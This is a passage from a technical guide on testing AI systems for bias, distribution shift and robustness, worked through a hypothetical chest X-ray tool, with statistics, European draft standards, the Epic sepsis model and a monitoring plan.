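If the tool detected 85 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 77% to 91%, so the test can't show whether the tool meets a 90% criterion or even an 80% one. The Wilson formula is safer for small samples than the usual margin of error. If the tool detected 50 out of 50, the usual formula would give a margin of zero, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

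The size of the gap is just as uncertain. If the tool also detects 95 of 100 urgent fixed-machine scans, the interval for that rate runs from about 89% to 98% and overlaps the one for portable scans. It is a common mistake to infer from such an overlap that there may be no difference. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range for the gap itself of about 2 to 19 percentage points. The tool probably does worse on portable scans, but the test does not show whether the problem is trivial or severe.

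To find even 100 urgent portable scans when 2% of scans are urgent, the assessor would need about 5,000 portable scans, which the new hospital produces in six or seven weeks. A test set with the training hospitals' mix would need 50,000 scans in total. Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. If 20 of the urgent portable scans are of women over 80 and the tool detects 17, the rate is again 85%, but the interval runs from 64% to 95%.

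Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If a tool works equally well for every group, and an assessor makes 20 independent comparisons that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The assessor should therefore name the most important groups in advance and treat unexpected differences in other groups as reasons to collect more data.

A gap in detection rates between two groups may come from another factor, such as the machines used to scan them. For example, half of the hospital's patients might be men, with 60% of men's scans taken on portable machines compared with 20% of women's. If the tool detects 95% of urgent findings on fixed machines and 85% on portable ones for both sexes, it will detect 89% in men and 93% in women. This four-point gap affects patients, but collecting more scans of men wouldn't close it because it comes from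 the machines. The assessor can identify the cause by comparing men and women within each type of machine.

Recent medical models still perform worse for some demographic groups. Yang, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested models that learn from X-rays paired with text rather than from separate labels. Across five datasets from several countries, the models missed disease in women and Black patients more often than board-certified radiologists did, and the problem was worse for Black women. The models' internal calculations also contained considerable demographic information about patients, which the models could have used as a shortcut in diagnosis, though this doesn't prove that they did.

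### ETSI's 18 metrics

Several of these checks appear among the 18 data-quality metrics that ETSI published in May 2026. Eight describe the values themselves: accuracy, precision, completeness, consistency, integrity, uniqueness, redundancy and reliability. Availability and timeliness concern access to the data, lineage and traceability concern its documentation, and anonymity and confidentiality concern privacy. The remaining four are coverage, label quality, measurement bias and representation bias. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group behind the ETSI report also built an open-source tool that scores datasets against all 18.

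ETSI tried the metrics on two public datasets. The first contains 20,631 rows of sensor readings from a NASA simulation of 100 jet engines. The second contains 32,561 real records from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to train models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Dataset | Metric | Score | What ETSI checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | Accuracy | 100% | Whether 192 readings from one engine lay within three standard deviations of their own average |
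| Engines | Timeliness | 99.4% | Whether data arrived within 100 milliseconds, using simulated network delays |
| Engines | Traceability | 75% | Whether the documentation covered four items; some units were unclear |
| Census | Completeness | 99.1% | How many entries were missing, after a search for the question marks that stood for them |
| Census | Coverage | 100% | Whether all five racial categories appeared |
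| Census | Label quality | 100% | Whether 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 had the high-income label |
| Census | Representation bias | 0.36 | The share of women with high incomes divided by the share of men |

The trials show that people can calculate the metrics, but some of the scores measure less than their names suggest. The accuracy check compared the readings with their own average, so a sensor that always read 20 degrees too high would have passed. The label check covered less than 0.5% of the records, and those were the easy cases. Coverage would be 100% even if the dataset contained only one person from each racial category. The X-ray tool's training data would also score 100%, because it includes both kinds of machine.

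Representation bias is the most confusing of these metrics because it compares outcomes and doesn't measure whether a group is under-represented. In the census data, 10.9% of women and 30.6% of men had high incomes, a ratio of 0.36, which is far below ETSI's warning threshold of 0.8. A dataset that recorded the incomes of 1994 perfectly could get the same score. Women are also under-represented in the data, which an assessor who relied on the metric's name would have missed. They supplied 33% of the records, so their representation ratio is about 0.66 if the intended population is half female.

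ETSI acknowledges that many of the metrics depend on information from outside the dataset. For example, checking the accuracy of people's stated incomes requires something like tax records. ETSI recommends a formal specification and standard test methods as the next steps.

### What the draft European standards require

Of the two European drafts on data, prEN 18284 deals with dataset quality and covers how developers design, collect and prepare datasets. According to CEN/CENELEC's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it defines metrics and methods for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness in training, validation and test data. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025) gives an outline of the draft from June 2025, when he led the working group. The outline had separate parts for raw data and for labels, and it called for "semantic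 independence" of the test data. Semantic independence matters for leakage because two X-rays of the same patient are not independent evidence, even though they are different files.

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers in more detail what a provider must decide. According to Napolitano, the provider has to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it must choose and justify a metric and set its error tolerance before testing. The results go into a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes.

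A provider that starts from the Charter's list could miss the X-ray tool's largest known gap, because the list doesn't include the type of X-ray machine. A careful provider would add portable scans because sicker patients need them, but a less careful one could compare men with women, find a modest difference and stop. The scope has a similar weakness. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) describes the scope as bias that the provider and deployer don't want, judged by their own specification. A company could then argue, much as Meta did, that it designed the system to produce the uneven result. Discrimination law would still apply, but someone would have to bring a case, and Napolitano points out that only providers and authorities see the bias profile.

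Neither text is final. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters aimed to send both texts to the Commission by 15 June. The bias draft opened for public comment in October. Meanwhile, assessors can use ISO/IEC (2024), a specification on treating unwanted bias that covers data sources, labels, provenance and testing. *Standardised bias?* stresses that the European version of this specification is a technical specification rather than a standard.

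### When the sensitive trait is missing or off limits

A hospital that wants to compare detection rates between ethnic groups may not have recorded ethnicity. If it has, data protection law restricts how it can use that information, because ethnicity is a special category of data, like religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't special categories, so comparing detection rates by sex or age is less restricted.

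Since the 2026 amendment, the hospital may use such data itself to look for bias if this is strictly necessary. Under the original permission, which AESIA reproduces, the user also could not pass the data to anyone else and had to record in writing why other data wouldn't do. An outside assessor should plan for the same limits, and could have the hospital run the comparison and hand over only the totals for each group.

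What counts as "strictly necessary" will remain a matter of judgement. Davenport said in 2025 that his group was not writing a standard for the permission, partly because nobody knew how to standardise that phrase. A provider may therefore avoid sensitive data altogether out of caution, and never find out whether its system works worse for a minority.

If patients' ethnicity is not recorded, it is usually best to ask a sample of them for it, with their consent. Some analysts instead guess ethnicity from surnames or postcodes, but wrong guesses hide part of the performance gap between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have true detection rates of 95% and 85%, and the guess is wrong for 20% of each group. If the errors are unrelated to the tool's performance, the measured rates will be 93% and 87%, which shrinks the gap from ten points to six. A small measured gap is therefore weak evidence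 of equal performance. Guessing people's ethnicity also raises legal and ethical problems. If neither approach is possible, the robustness claim should list ethnicity among its exclusions.

### Language models trained on web text

Calculating the representation ratio requires an intended population for the denominator, but nobody has defined one for a language model trained on web text. It could be everyone who writes online, everyone who speaks the languages concerned or everyone who will use the model, and each choice would give a different ratio. Developers can still report the text's languages, source websites and dates, and the filters applied to it, but these details do not show whether the data is representative.

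A product built on the model does have an intended population. If the hospital uses a language model to rewrite radiology reports in plain language for its patients, the relevant population is those patients and their reports, and the assessor can build a test set to match them. Article 10 helps a little, since it lets a provider meet the data requirements with a combination of datasets. But a good test set can't fix problems in the web text the model was trained on, or explain a failure that began there.

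The assessor can also change one detail at a time, for example by running each of 500 reports twice, once with a name common in one ethnic group and once with a name common in another. Suppose the model leaves out an urgent finding only under the first name in 12 reports and only under the second in 3. If the names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the result is reason to run a larger test. The assessor doesn't need to know any patient's real ethnicity to use this method. But it only tests the effect of names, and a model that passes could still produce worse summaries in some patients' languages.

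### Do balanced data guarantee fair results?

A common proposal is to give every group the same weight in training, on the assumption that a model trained on balanced data will treat people fairly. This has some merit, because a shortage of data does hurt small groups. Zech and colleagues also found that making pneumonia equally common at both institutions removed most of the benefit of using the institution as a shortcut for predicting it.

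Even when a dataset has equal numbers of cases from each group, one group's cases can be harder. Retraining the X-ray tool on as many portable scans as fixed ones might raise its detection rate on portable scans above 85%, but an image that shows less of the lung still gives the model less to learn from. Balanced data can also have worse labels for one group, or contain the drain shortcut in both groups.

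More fundamentally, fairness has several definitions, which can conflict even when the groups are the same size. Napolitano gives an example with 100 job applicants in blue shoes, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 in red shoes, of whom 20 are. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group and 10% of the unqualified. It then recommends 45 blue-shoe applicants, of whom 40 are qualified, and 24 red-shoe applicants, of whom 16 are. The error rates are identical, but 89% of the recommended blue-shoe applicants are qualified, compared with 67% of the recommended red-shoe applicants. The tool also recommends almost twice as many blue-shoe applicants. As long as the share of qualified applicants differs between the groups and the tool makes mistakes, no choice of training data can make all of these measures equal.

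The provider therefore has to decide which difference matters most and defend that choice. For the X-ray tool, the provider should probably equalise detection rates, because a missed collapsed lung can kill a patient, while a false flag takes a radiologist a few minutes to check. But the limit on false flags should apply to each kind of machine separately, or the provider could equalise the rates by flagging nearly every portable scan.

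## Measuring the shift between training data and use

An assessor who has both figures can see the X-ray tool's move from 10% to 40% portable scans without statistics. To find subtler changes, such as a software update that makes every image slightly sharper, the assessor has to compare large sets of images. The comparison can show that the data have shifted, but working out how many more findings the tool will miss takes further steps.

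### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as an X-ray, and y the correct answer, urgent or not. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of scan and answer occurs. It splits into two factors in two ways:

**P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)**

P(y | x) is the probability of each answer for a given scan, and P(x | y) describes what urgent and non-urgent scans look like.

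In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) doesn't. The rise in portable scans is an example, because the hospital produces a different mix of scans but any particular scan is as likely to be urgent as before.

In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) doesn't. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a study of ways to detect shift, defines it this way. Suppose the new hospital became a trauma centre and urgent findings rose from 2% to 4% of scans, while each kind of finding looked the same as before. The tool would still detect 91% of urgent findings, but it would miss 360 a year instead of 180. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) says instead that P(y | x) stays fixed. This looks like a slip, because a borderline scan becomes more likely to be urgent when urgent findings become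 twice as common.

In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same scan has a different correct answer. This would happen if the hospital began to count very small lung collapses as urgent.

Real shifts are often mixtures. Sicker patients get portable scans, so a hospital that takes more of them probably has more urgent findings too.

### From portable scans to missed findings

If s is the share of portable scans, and urgent findings are equally common on both kinds of machine, then:

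**detection rate = 95% × (1 − s) + 85% × s**

Raising s from 10% to 40% lowers the rate from 94% to 91% and increases yearly misses from 120 to 180, or by 20 for every ten-percentage-point rise in s.

The estimate of 150 misses assumes that urgent findings are equally common on portable and other scans. If they were three times as common on portable scans, and the yearly total were still 2,000, there would be about 233 misses.

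This calculation is the best measure of the shift's effect. An assessor who lacks the machine records or the separate detection rates has to first check whether the data have changed.

### Testing one feature at a time

For a feature with categories, such as the kind of machine, the usual choice is the chi-squared test. It compares the number of cases observed in each category, O, with the number expected if nothing had changed, E:

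**X² = Σ (O − E)² ÷ E**

At the training hospitals' mix, the assessor would expect 10 portable and 90 fixed scans out of 100. The new hospital's 100 scans include 40 portable and 60 fixed, so X² is 900 ÷ 10 + 900 ÷ 90, or 100. If the mix had not changed, X² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

For a numerical feature, such as an image's average brightness, the assessor can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every brightness level z, F(z) is the share of scans at or below that level. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

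**Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|**

If 30% of the old scans and 55% of the new ones fall below some level, and no other level shows a wider gap, Z is 0.25. A table or program then gives the probability that a gap this large would arise by chance.

Tests like these are easy to explain, but they miss changes in combinations of features. If portable scans became more common among women and less common among men, the totals for each type of machine and each sex could stay the same.

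### The population stability index

Banks have a long-standing reason to look for shift before they can measure errors. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, a bank that predicts defaults over the next 12 months has to wait 12 months to find out whether it was right. In the meantime, many banks monitor their applicants with the population stability index (PSI). If oᵢ is the old share of cases in category i and nᵢ is the new share, then:

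**PSI = Σ (nᵢ − oᵢ) × ln(nᵢ ÷ oᵢ)**

For the X-ray tool:

**PSI = (0.4 − 0.1) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) + (0.6 − 0.9) × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54**

The shares must be entered as proportions, because percentages make the index 100 times too large. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains this mistake in a study of US cancer statistics.

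By convention, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and one above 0.25 may mean that the model needs rebuilding. The X-ray tool's PSI of 0.54 is well above the top threshold. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring and point out that the thresholds don't account for sample size. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the top threshold at 0.2 rather than 0.25.

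In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten equally common categories, whether the index reached the alarm level of 0.25 depended more on sample size than on the shift. With no shift, it reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 cases. With a moderate shift, for which the true index was 0.10, it reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500.

An assessor could correct for this by setting the alarm level according to the number of cases. When nothing has changed, the number of cases times the PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so with ten categories the 5% alarm level would be about 0.34 for 50 cases and 0.004 for 4,000. But a level of 0.004 would flag changes too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose checking whether any category's share has moved by more than a tolerance set in advance. The hospital could base its tolerance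 on how many extra misses it will accept. Each extra percentage point of portable scans adds two misses a year, so if it will accept ten more, the tolerance is five points.

### Comparing whole images

An X-ray has far too many pixels to test one by one. The assessor can instead run each scan through a neural network that condenses it into a short list of numbers, perhaps 32 or 64, and compare the lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two scans a and b:

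**k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² ÷ σ)**

The result is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and researchers often set it to the median distance between scans. Then:

**MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new)**

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set but 0.5 between the sets, MMD² is 0.2. If the sets come from the same distribution, it should be about zero.

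To judge whether 0.2 is large, the assessor pools all the scans, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². Suppose the assessor does this 999 times and four of the splits give a value of at least 0.2. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if nothing has changed, is (4 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.005.

The assessor can also train a classifier to tell old scans from new ones, using equal numbers of each, with half of the scans for training and the other half for testing. If its accuracy is clearly above 50%, the two sets differ. A classifier that could distinguish only the kind of machine would label every scan from a portable machine "new" and every scan from a fixed one "old". It would correctly label 90% of the old scans and 40% of the new ones, or 65% overall. On 200 test scans, that is 130 correct labels, whereas random guessing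 would seldom give more than 114.

The assessor can also examine the scans that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, which in this case would be portable ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having an expert label those scans and checking the original model on them, as a rough test of whether the shift is harmful. But a classifier may also tell new scans from old ones by something trivial, such as the date printed in the corner of each image, so the assessor should remove such marks first. Roschewitz and colleagues note that training a new classifier for every batch is impractical for continuous monitoring.

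### Large samples and repeated tests

Suppose the hospital's share of portable scans rises from 40% to 40.5% over a year. With 100,000 scans, X² is about 10.4 and the p-value is about 0.001, so the test would flag the change. The change is real, but it adds only one missed finding a year. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in the cancer statistics, which cover hundreds of thousands of patients a year. Most of their chi-squared tests were significant, but no effect size exceeded 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

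Repeated tests produce false alarms just as comparisons of many subgroups do. With one independent test a week at the 5% level, the hospital has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a weekly test would raise an alarm only if its p-value were below about 0.001. This lowers the chance of any false alarm in the year to about 5%, but the hospital will take longer to notice small shifts. The same correction applies when the assessor tests many features at once.

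### Detecting a shift and measuring its effect

The PSI is 0.54 whether portable scans rise from 10% to 40% or fall from 40% to 10%, but the fall reduces the number of findings the tool misses. A harmful shift can also have a low PSI. Suppose the tool detects none of the urgent findings on scans from one rare type of machine and 95% of those on other scans. If the rare machine's share grew from 1% to 4%, the PSI would be 0.04, too low to require action, but the tool would miss 57 more findings a year, almost as many as the 60 added by the rise in portable scans.

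Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test on the images and a model's outputs detected a large shift, with some delay, but the model's average AUC across 14 conditions stayed roughly flat. Such an average can hide a drop in one condition. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the averages moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions were more sensitive.

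Sample size also limited what the test could detect. With 4,000 images, it detected a 40% increase in the proportion of men, but with 500 it detected no change. The hypothetical hospital would need about two weeks to produce 4,000 scans, and a small clinic might need months.

Monitors also differ in whether they compare images or the model's outputs. Roschewitz and colleagues found that comparing outputs was better for detecting a change in how common a disease was, but worse for detecting changes in machines or patients. On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of simulated changes in the proportion of women. On 250 mammogram exams, it detected 25% of scanner changes, whereas most of the image-based tests detected at least 80%.

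They used this difference to identify the kind of shift. When either test detects a shift, their method estimates how common the disease is in the new data, resamples the old data to match, and compares the images again. If the images no longer differ, the cause was label shift. If they still differ, covariate shift is present, and a second comparison of the outputs shows whether label shift is present too. The distinction affects the remedy, because adjusting the scores for a more common disease can make them worse if the cause is a new scanner. The method has no category for concept shift.

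*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between alarms and harm more directly. The researchers applied 30 alterations, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, to chest X-rays and ran the images through two public models. A monitor on each model's internal representation of the images raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, compared with 52% for a monitor on the outputs. The researchers then changed the representation only in ways that the model's final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six trials, even though the change could not affect any patient.

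The output monitor, which tracks the shift in the average predicted probability, was the best predictor of changes in the Brier score, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true outcomes. But it predicted falls in AUC less accurately than assuming the average fall every time. Both models also had AUCs (0.73 and 0.71) below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. Two further models that scored above 0.75 gave the same result in the trials with unchanged outputs.

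### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, an assessor can often estimate performance at the new hospital from the old test results. Importance weighting counts each old case more or less heavily, according to how common such cases are in the new data:

**w(x) = P_new(x) ÷ P_old(x)**

**estimated error rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × error(xᵢ)**

Here error(xᵢ) is 1 if the tool got case i wrong and 0 if it got it right. Suppose the provider's old test set contains 1,000 urgent scans. The tool missed 45 of the 900 from fixed machines and 15 of the 100 from portable ones, so it detected 94%. Each portable scan gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4, and each fixed scan gets 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two-thirds. The weighted number of misses is 45 × ⅔ + 15 × 4 = 90, which gives the correct detection rate of 91% without using any labels from the new hospital.

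If nobody recorded the kind of machine, the classifier that distinguishes old scans from new can be used to calculate the weights. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a scan a probability c of being new, that scan's weight is c ÷ (1 − c). For a portable scan, c would be 0.8, so the weight would again be 4.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because two-thirds of the weighted misses come from only 15 scans. The 1,000 weighted scans give an estimate about as precise as 500 unweighted scans would, according to a standard approximation, (Σw)² ÷ Σw². If the old test set had no portable scans, the assessor would have to collect some, because there would be none to weight.

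### Other estimates without new labels

Under label shift, the share of scans that the tool flags is enough to estimate how common urgent findings are. Suppose the tool detects 91% of urgent findings and flags 5% of other scans. If f is the share of all scans it flags, then:

**share of urgent findings = (f − 5%) ÷ (91% − 5%)**

When 2% of scans have urgent findings, the tool flags about 6.7% of all scans. If the flagged share rises to 8.44%, the formula estimates that 4% of scans have urgent findings. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a version for any number of categories, which inverts the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true category. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that such methods assume a reasonably accurate model, though later papers rarely mention this. The methods also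 assume that only the share of each category has changed. If noisier images raised the rate of false flags from 5% to 6.8%, the tool would also flag about 8.44% of scans, and the formula's estimate of urgent findings would wrongly double.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tries to predict performance on images more directly. It simulates what existing X-rays would look like if they came from another scanner or another group of patients, then tests the model on the simulated images. The predicted changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional method. But Kendall's tau, which measures whether the changes were ranked correctly, was only 0.49, so about a quarter of all pairs were in the wrong order. The high correlation may come largely from separating big changes due to scanners from small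 ones due to demographics, which were harder to predict.

*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) has the more modest aim of ranking models for a new hospital without labels from it. The method ranked six chest X-ray models across three moves between hospitals. At best, its ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true order, which means two adjacent models were swapped. Such a ranking could help a hospital choose between products, but even the best of the six models may miss too many findings.

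### Why concept shift defeats these methods

All of these methods use the new scans and the model's outputs, which don't include the new correct answers. Suppose the hospital starts to count very small collapsed lungs as urgent, which adds 500 urgent findings a year, and the tool flags 100 of them. The tool now misses 580 of 2,500 urgent findings, so its detection rate has fallen from 91% to 77%. But the scans and scores are the same as before, so compared with the hospital's earlier scans, the PSI is zero, every importance weight is 1, and the estimated detection rate is still 91%.

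A better statistic won't solve this problem. Rabanser and colleagues note that correcting for shift is impossible without assumptions about what has stayed the same, and under concept shift the relationship the model learned, P(y | x), has changed. A method that handles concept shift needs some information about the new answers. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) includes experiments in which the relationship between inputs and answers changes, but its method uses pairs of new batches with different shares of positive cases, such as 80% and 20%, and those shares are a weak form of label. For the hospital, the simplest protection is to have radiologists label a sample of recent scans under the current definition.

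### The Epic sepsis model

Disagreement over the correct answer also helps explain a well-known failure. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of health-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a validation of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. It had an AUC of 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. MedCity News (2021) misreported this figure as the share of patients the model classified correctly. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients.

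Epic had claimed substantially better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, while his team used clinical criteria. A test for shift in the patients' data would not have revealed this difference. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that using antibiotic orders as an input may also have contributed. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already.

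The patients also changed. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* names dataset shift as a possible cause, but notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is overstretched.

The results from Michigan didn't hold everywhere. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust with their own data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems that had made this adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65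 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

The score threshold needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have detected less than 60% of its cases. At the thresholds that detected 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. These figures exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

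### Monitoring in use

A hospital that monitors the X-ray tool first needs a reference window, the period it compares new scans against. If it used the training data, staff would see a PSI of 0.54 every week and soon ignore it. A better reference is a period at the new hospital when someone checked the tool's performance, ideally a full year so that winter infections don't look like a shift.

The reference should then stay fixed until the next full check. Suppose the share of portable scans grows by one percentage point a month, from 40% to 70% in two and a half years. The PSI never exceeds 0.001 when measured against the previous month, but it reaches 0.38 against the original window. Yearly misses rise from 180 to 240.

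Labels arrive more slowly than scans. The hospital has only about 200 urgent portable scans every three months. If the tool detects 170 of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 79% to 89%, so the hospital needs three months to establish that the tool falls short of 90%. Some of the labels should come from a second reader who can't see the tool's flags. Kore and colleagues suggest using shift alarms to decide when to pay for labels. This saves money, but some random labelling should continue between alarms because the alarms can miss concept shift.

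A monitoring plan might look like this:

| Signal | Time needed | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of portable scans | A day | Recalculate the expected misses |
| Share of scans flagged | A week | Check whether urgent findings or false flags have increased |
| MMD on 4,000 scans | Two weeks | Look for new machines, settings or software |
| Detection rate on labelled portable scans | Three months | Restrict or retrain the tool if it clearly falls short of 90% |

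Public authorities give similar but less detailed guidance. EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends shift detection, data quality checks, regular retraining and a way for users to report problems. The nurses at Michigan show the value of user reports. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agency wrote with partners in four countries, recommends monitoring both inputs and outputs. It also advises that slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones an attack. That is a weak rule for a hospital, where a new machine or software update changes the images abruptly and an attacker could work slowly.

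### Language-model systems

The radiology reports that the hospital's language model rewrites for patients may also change, for example if a new scanner leads to longer reports or more patients need a translation. The assessor can condense each report into a list of numbers and use MMD or a classifier, as with images.

Many language-model systems also search a store of documents and add relevant passages to the model's input. If someone replaces the hospital's leaflet on collapsed lungs in that store, the same report can produce a different explanation. A test that compares only incoming reports would miss this change, so the hospital should record every change to the store and the passages added to the input for each answer.

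The company that runs the underlying model may also update it without telling the hospital. An update can invalidate every earlier test result, even though it isn't a distribution shift, since the inputs and the correct answers stay the same. The NSA advises users of another company's model to obtain assurances about its training data, but those wouldn't reveal an update. The hospital should ask for a contract that provides a fixed version and advance notice of changes.

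The hospital can also keep a set of, say, 500 reports and run them through the whole system every week, with people checking for omitted findings. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the hospital has to compare error rates rather than exact wording. If omissions rose from 10 to 20 in 500 reports, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, treating the two runs as independent. The hospital should therefore run the set again before it attributes the increase to an update.

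## Measuring and proving stability under limited disturbances

Monitoring shows how a system performs under changes that have already occurred. Before release, an assessor can introduce changes deliberately, for example by adding noise to stored X-rays or disconnecting a server, and measure the effects. For some models, the assessor can also prove mathematically that no change within a stated limit alters the output.

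### Choosing the disturbances

The main international guidance on these tests is the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks. The first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview that *Lost in Vagueness* calls highly generic. The third part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical tests. In mid-2026, ISO/IEC listed it as still a draft, with voting closed.

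The draft describes two ways to list the disturbances a system should withstand. Working top-down, the assessor breaks the intended setting into parts, such as the X-ray machine, the patient's position and the image feed, and identifies how each could vary or fail. Working bottom-up, the assessor starts from problems that have occurred in use and looks for kinds of disturbance missing from the first list.

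| Disturbance | How the assessor introduces it | Where the severity comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Add random variation to stored scans | Test images from each machine |
| Blur | Average each pixel with its neighbours | How far patients move during an exposure |
| Missing fields | Delete the patient's age or the machine type | How often those fields are empty in real records |
| Rephrased text | Swap letters, replace words or reword sentences | Typing errors and phrasing in past reports |
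| Failed sensor | Blank out rows of the image | Faults in the maintenance records |
| Failed software service | Delay or disconnect the image feed | Logs of past outages |

To measure noise, the hospital's engineers can X-ray a uniform block of plastic on each machine. A perfect machine would produce a flat grey image, so the standard deviation of the brightness shows how noisy the machine is. Suppose the standard deviation is typically 3 grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255, and 8 on the worst machine in service. The assessor should test with noise up to 8, and somewhat above it in case a detector wears out further.

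Stored scans already contain noise, and when independent sources of noise combine, the squares of their levels add. To raise the noise in a scan from 3 grey levels to 8, the assessor therefore adds noise of √(8² − 3²), or about 7.4 grey levels. Adding 8 would bring the total to about 8.5, which is more than the claim covers.

The draft requires testing each disturbance separately where possible, and then testing meaningful combinations. Six disturbances at four severities each need 24 separate tests, but testing every pair would take another 240. The assessor should combine disturbances that occur together, such as noise and blur on portable scans.

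### Plotting performance against severity

The assessor runs the same scans at each severity and plots the results. For scans from fixed machines, the figures might be:

| Noise (grey levels) | Urgent findings detected | Other scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (typical) | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 94% | 5% |
| 8 (worst machine in service) | 92% | 7% |
| 12 | 74% | 15% |

The claim for the X-ray tool requires it to detect at least 90% of urgent findings and flag no more than 5% of other scans, with noise up to the worst level found in service. With noise of 8 grey levels, the tool meets the detection requirement but flags too many other scans, so the assessor needs to plot both rates.

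Detection falls by only 3 points between 3 and 8 grey levels, but by 18 points between 8 and 12, a difference that an average over all four severities would hide. The hospital's worst machine is therefore close to the point where the tool stops being useful, and the hospital should repair any machine that exceeds 8.

Under the draft standard, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold the assessor set beforehand. Limiting the drop isn't enough, because a tool that performs poorly even without disturbances can pass. If noise reduced detection on portable scans from 85% to 84%, the drop would be small, but the tool would still be well below 90%. The claim for the X-ray tool avoids this problem by setting a minimum detection rate that applies at every severity.

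### Tests in which the output must stay the same

An assessor can run a metamorphic test by changing a scan in a way that can't affect the right answer, such as rotating it by one degree, and checking that the flag stays the same. The test compares the tool's outputs with each other rather than with a radiologist's judgement, so it doesn't need labels and the hospital can run it on all of its recent scans.

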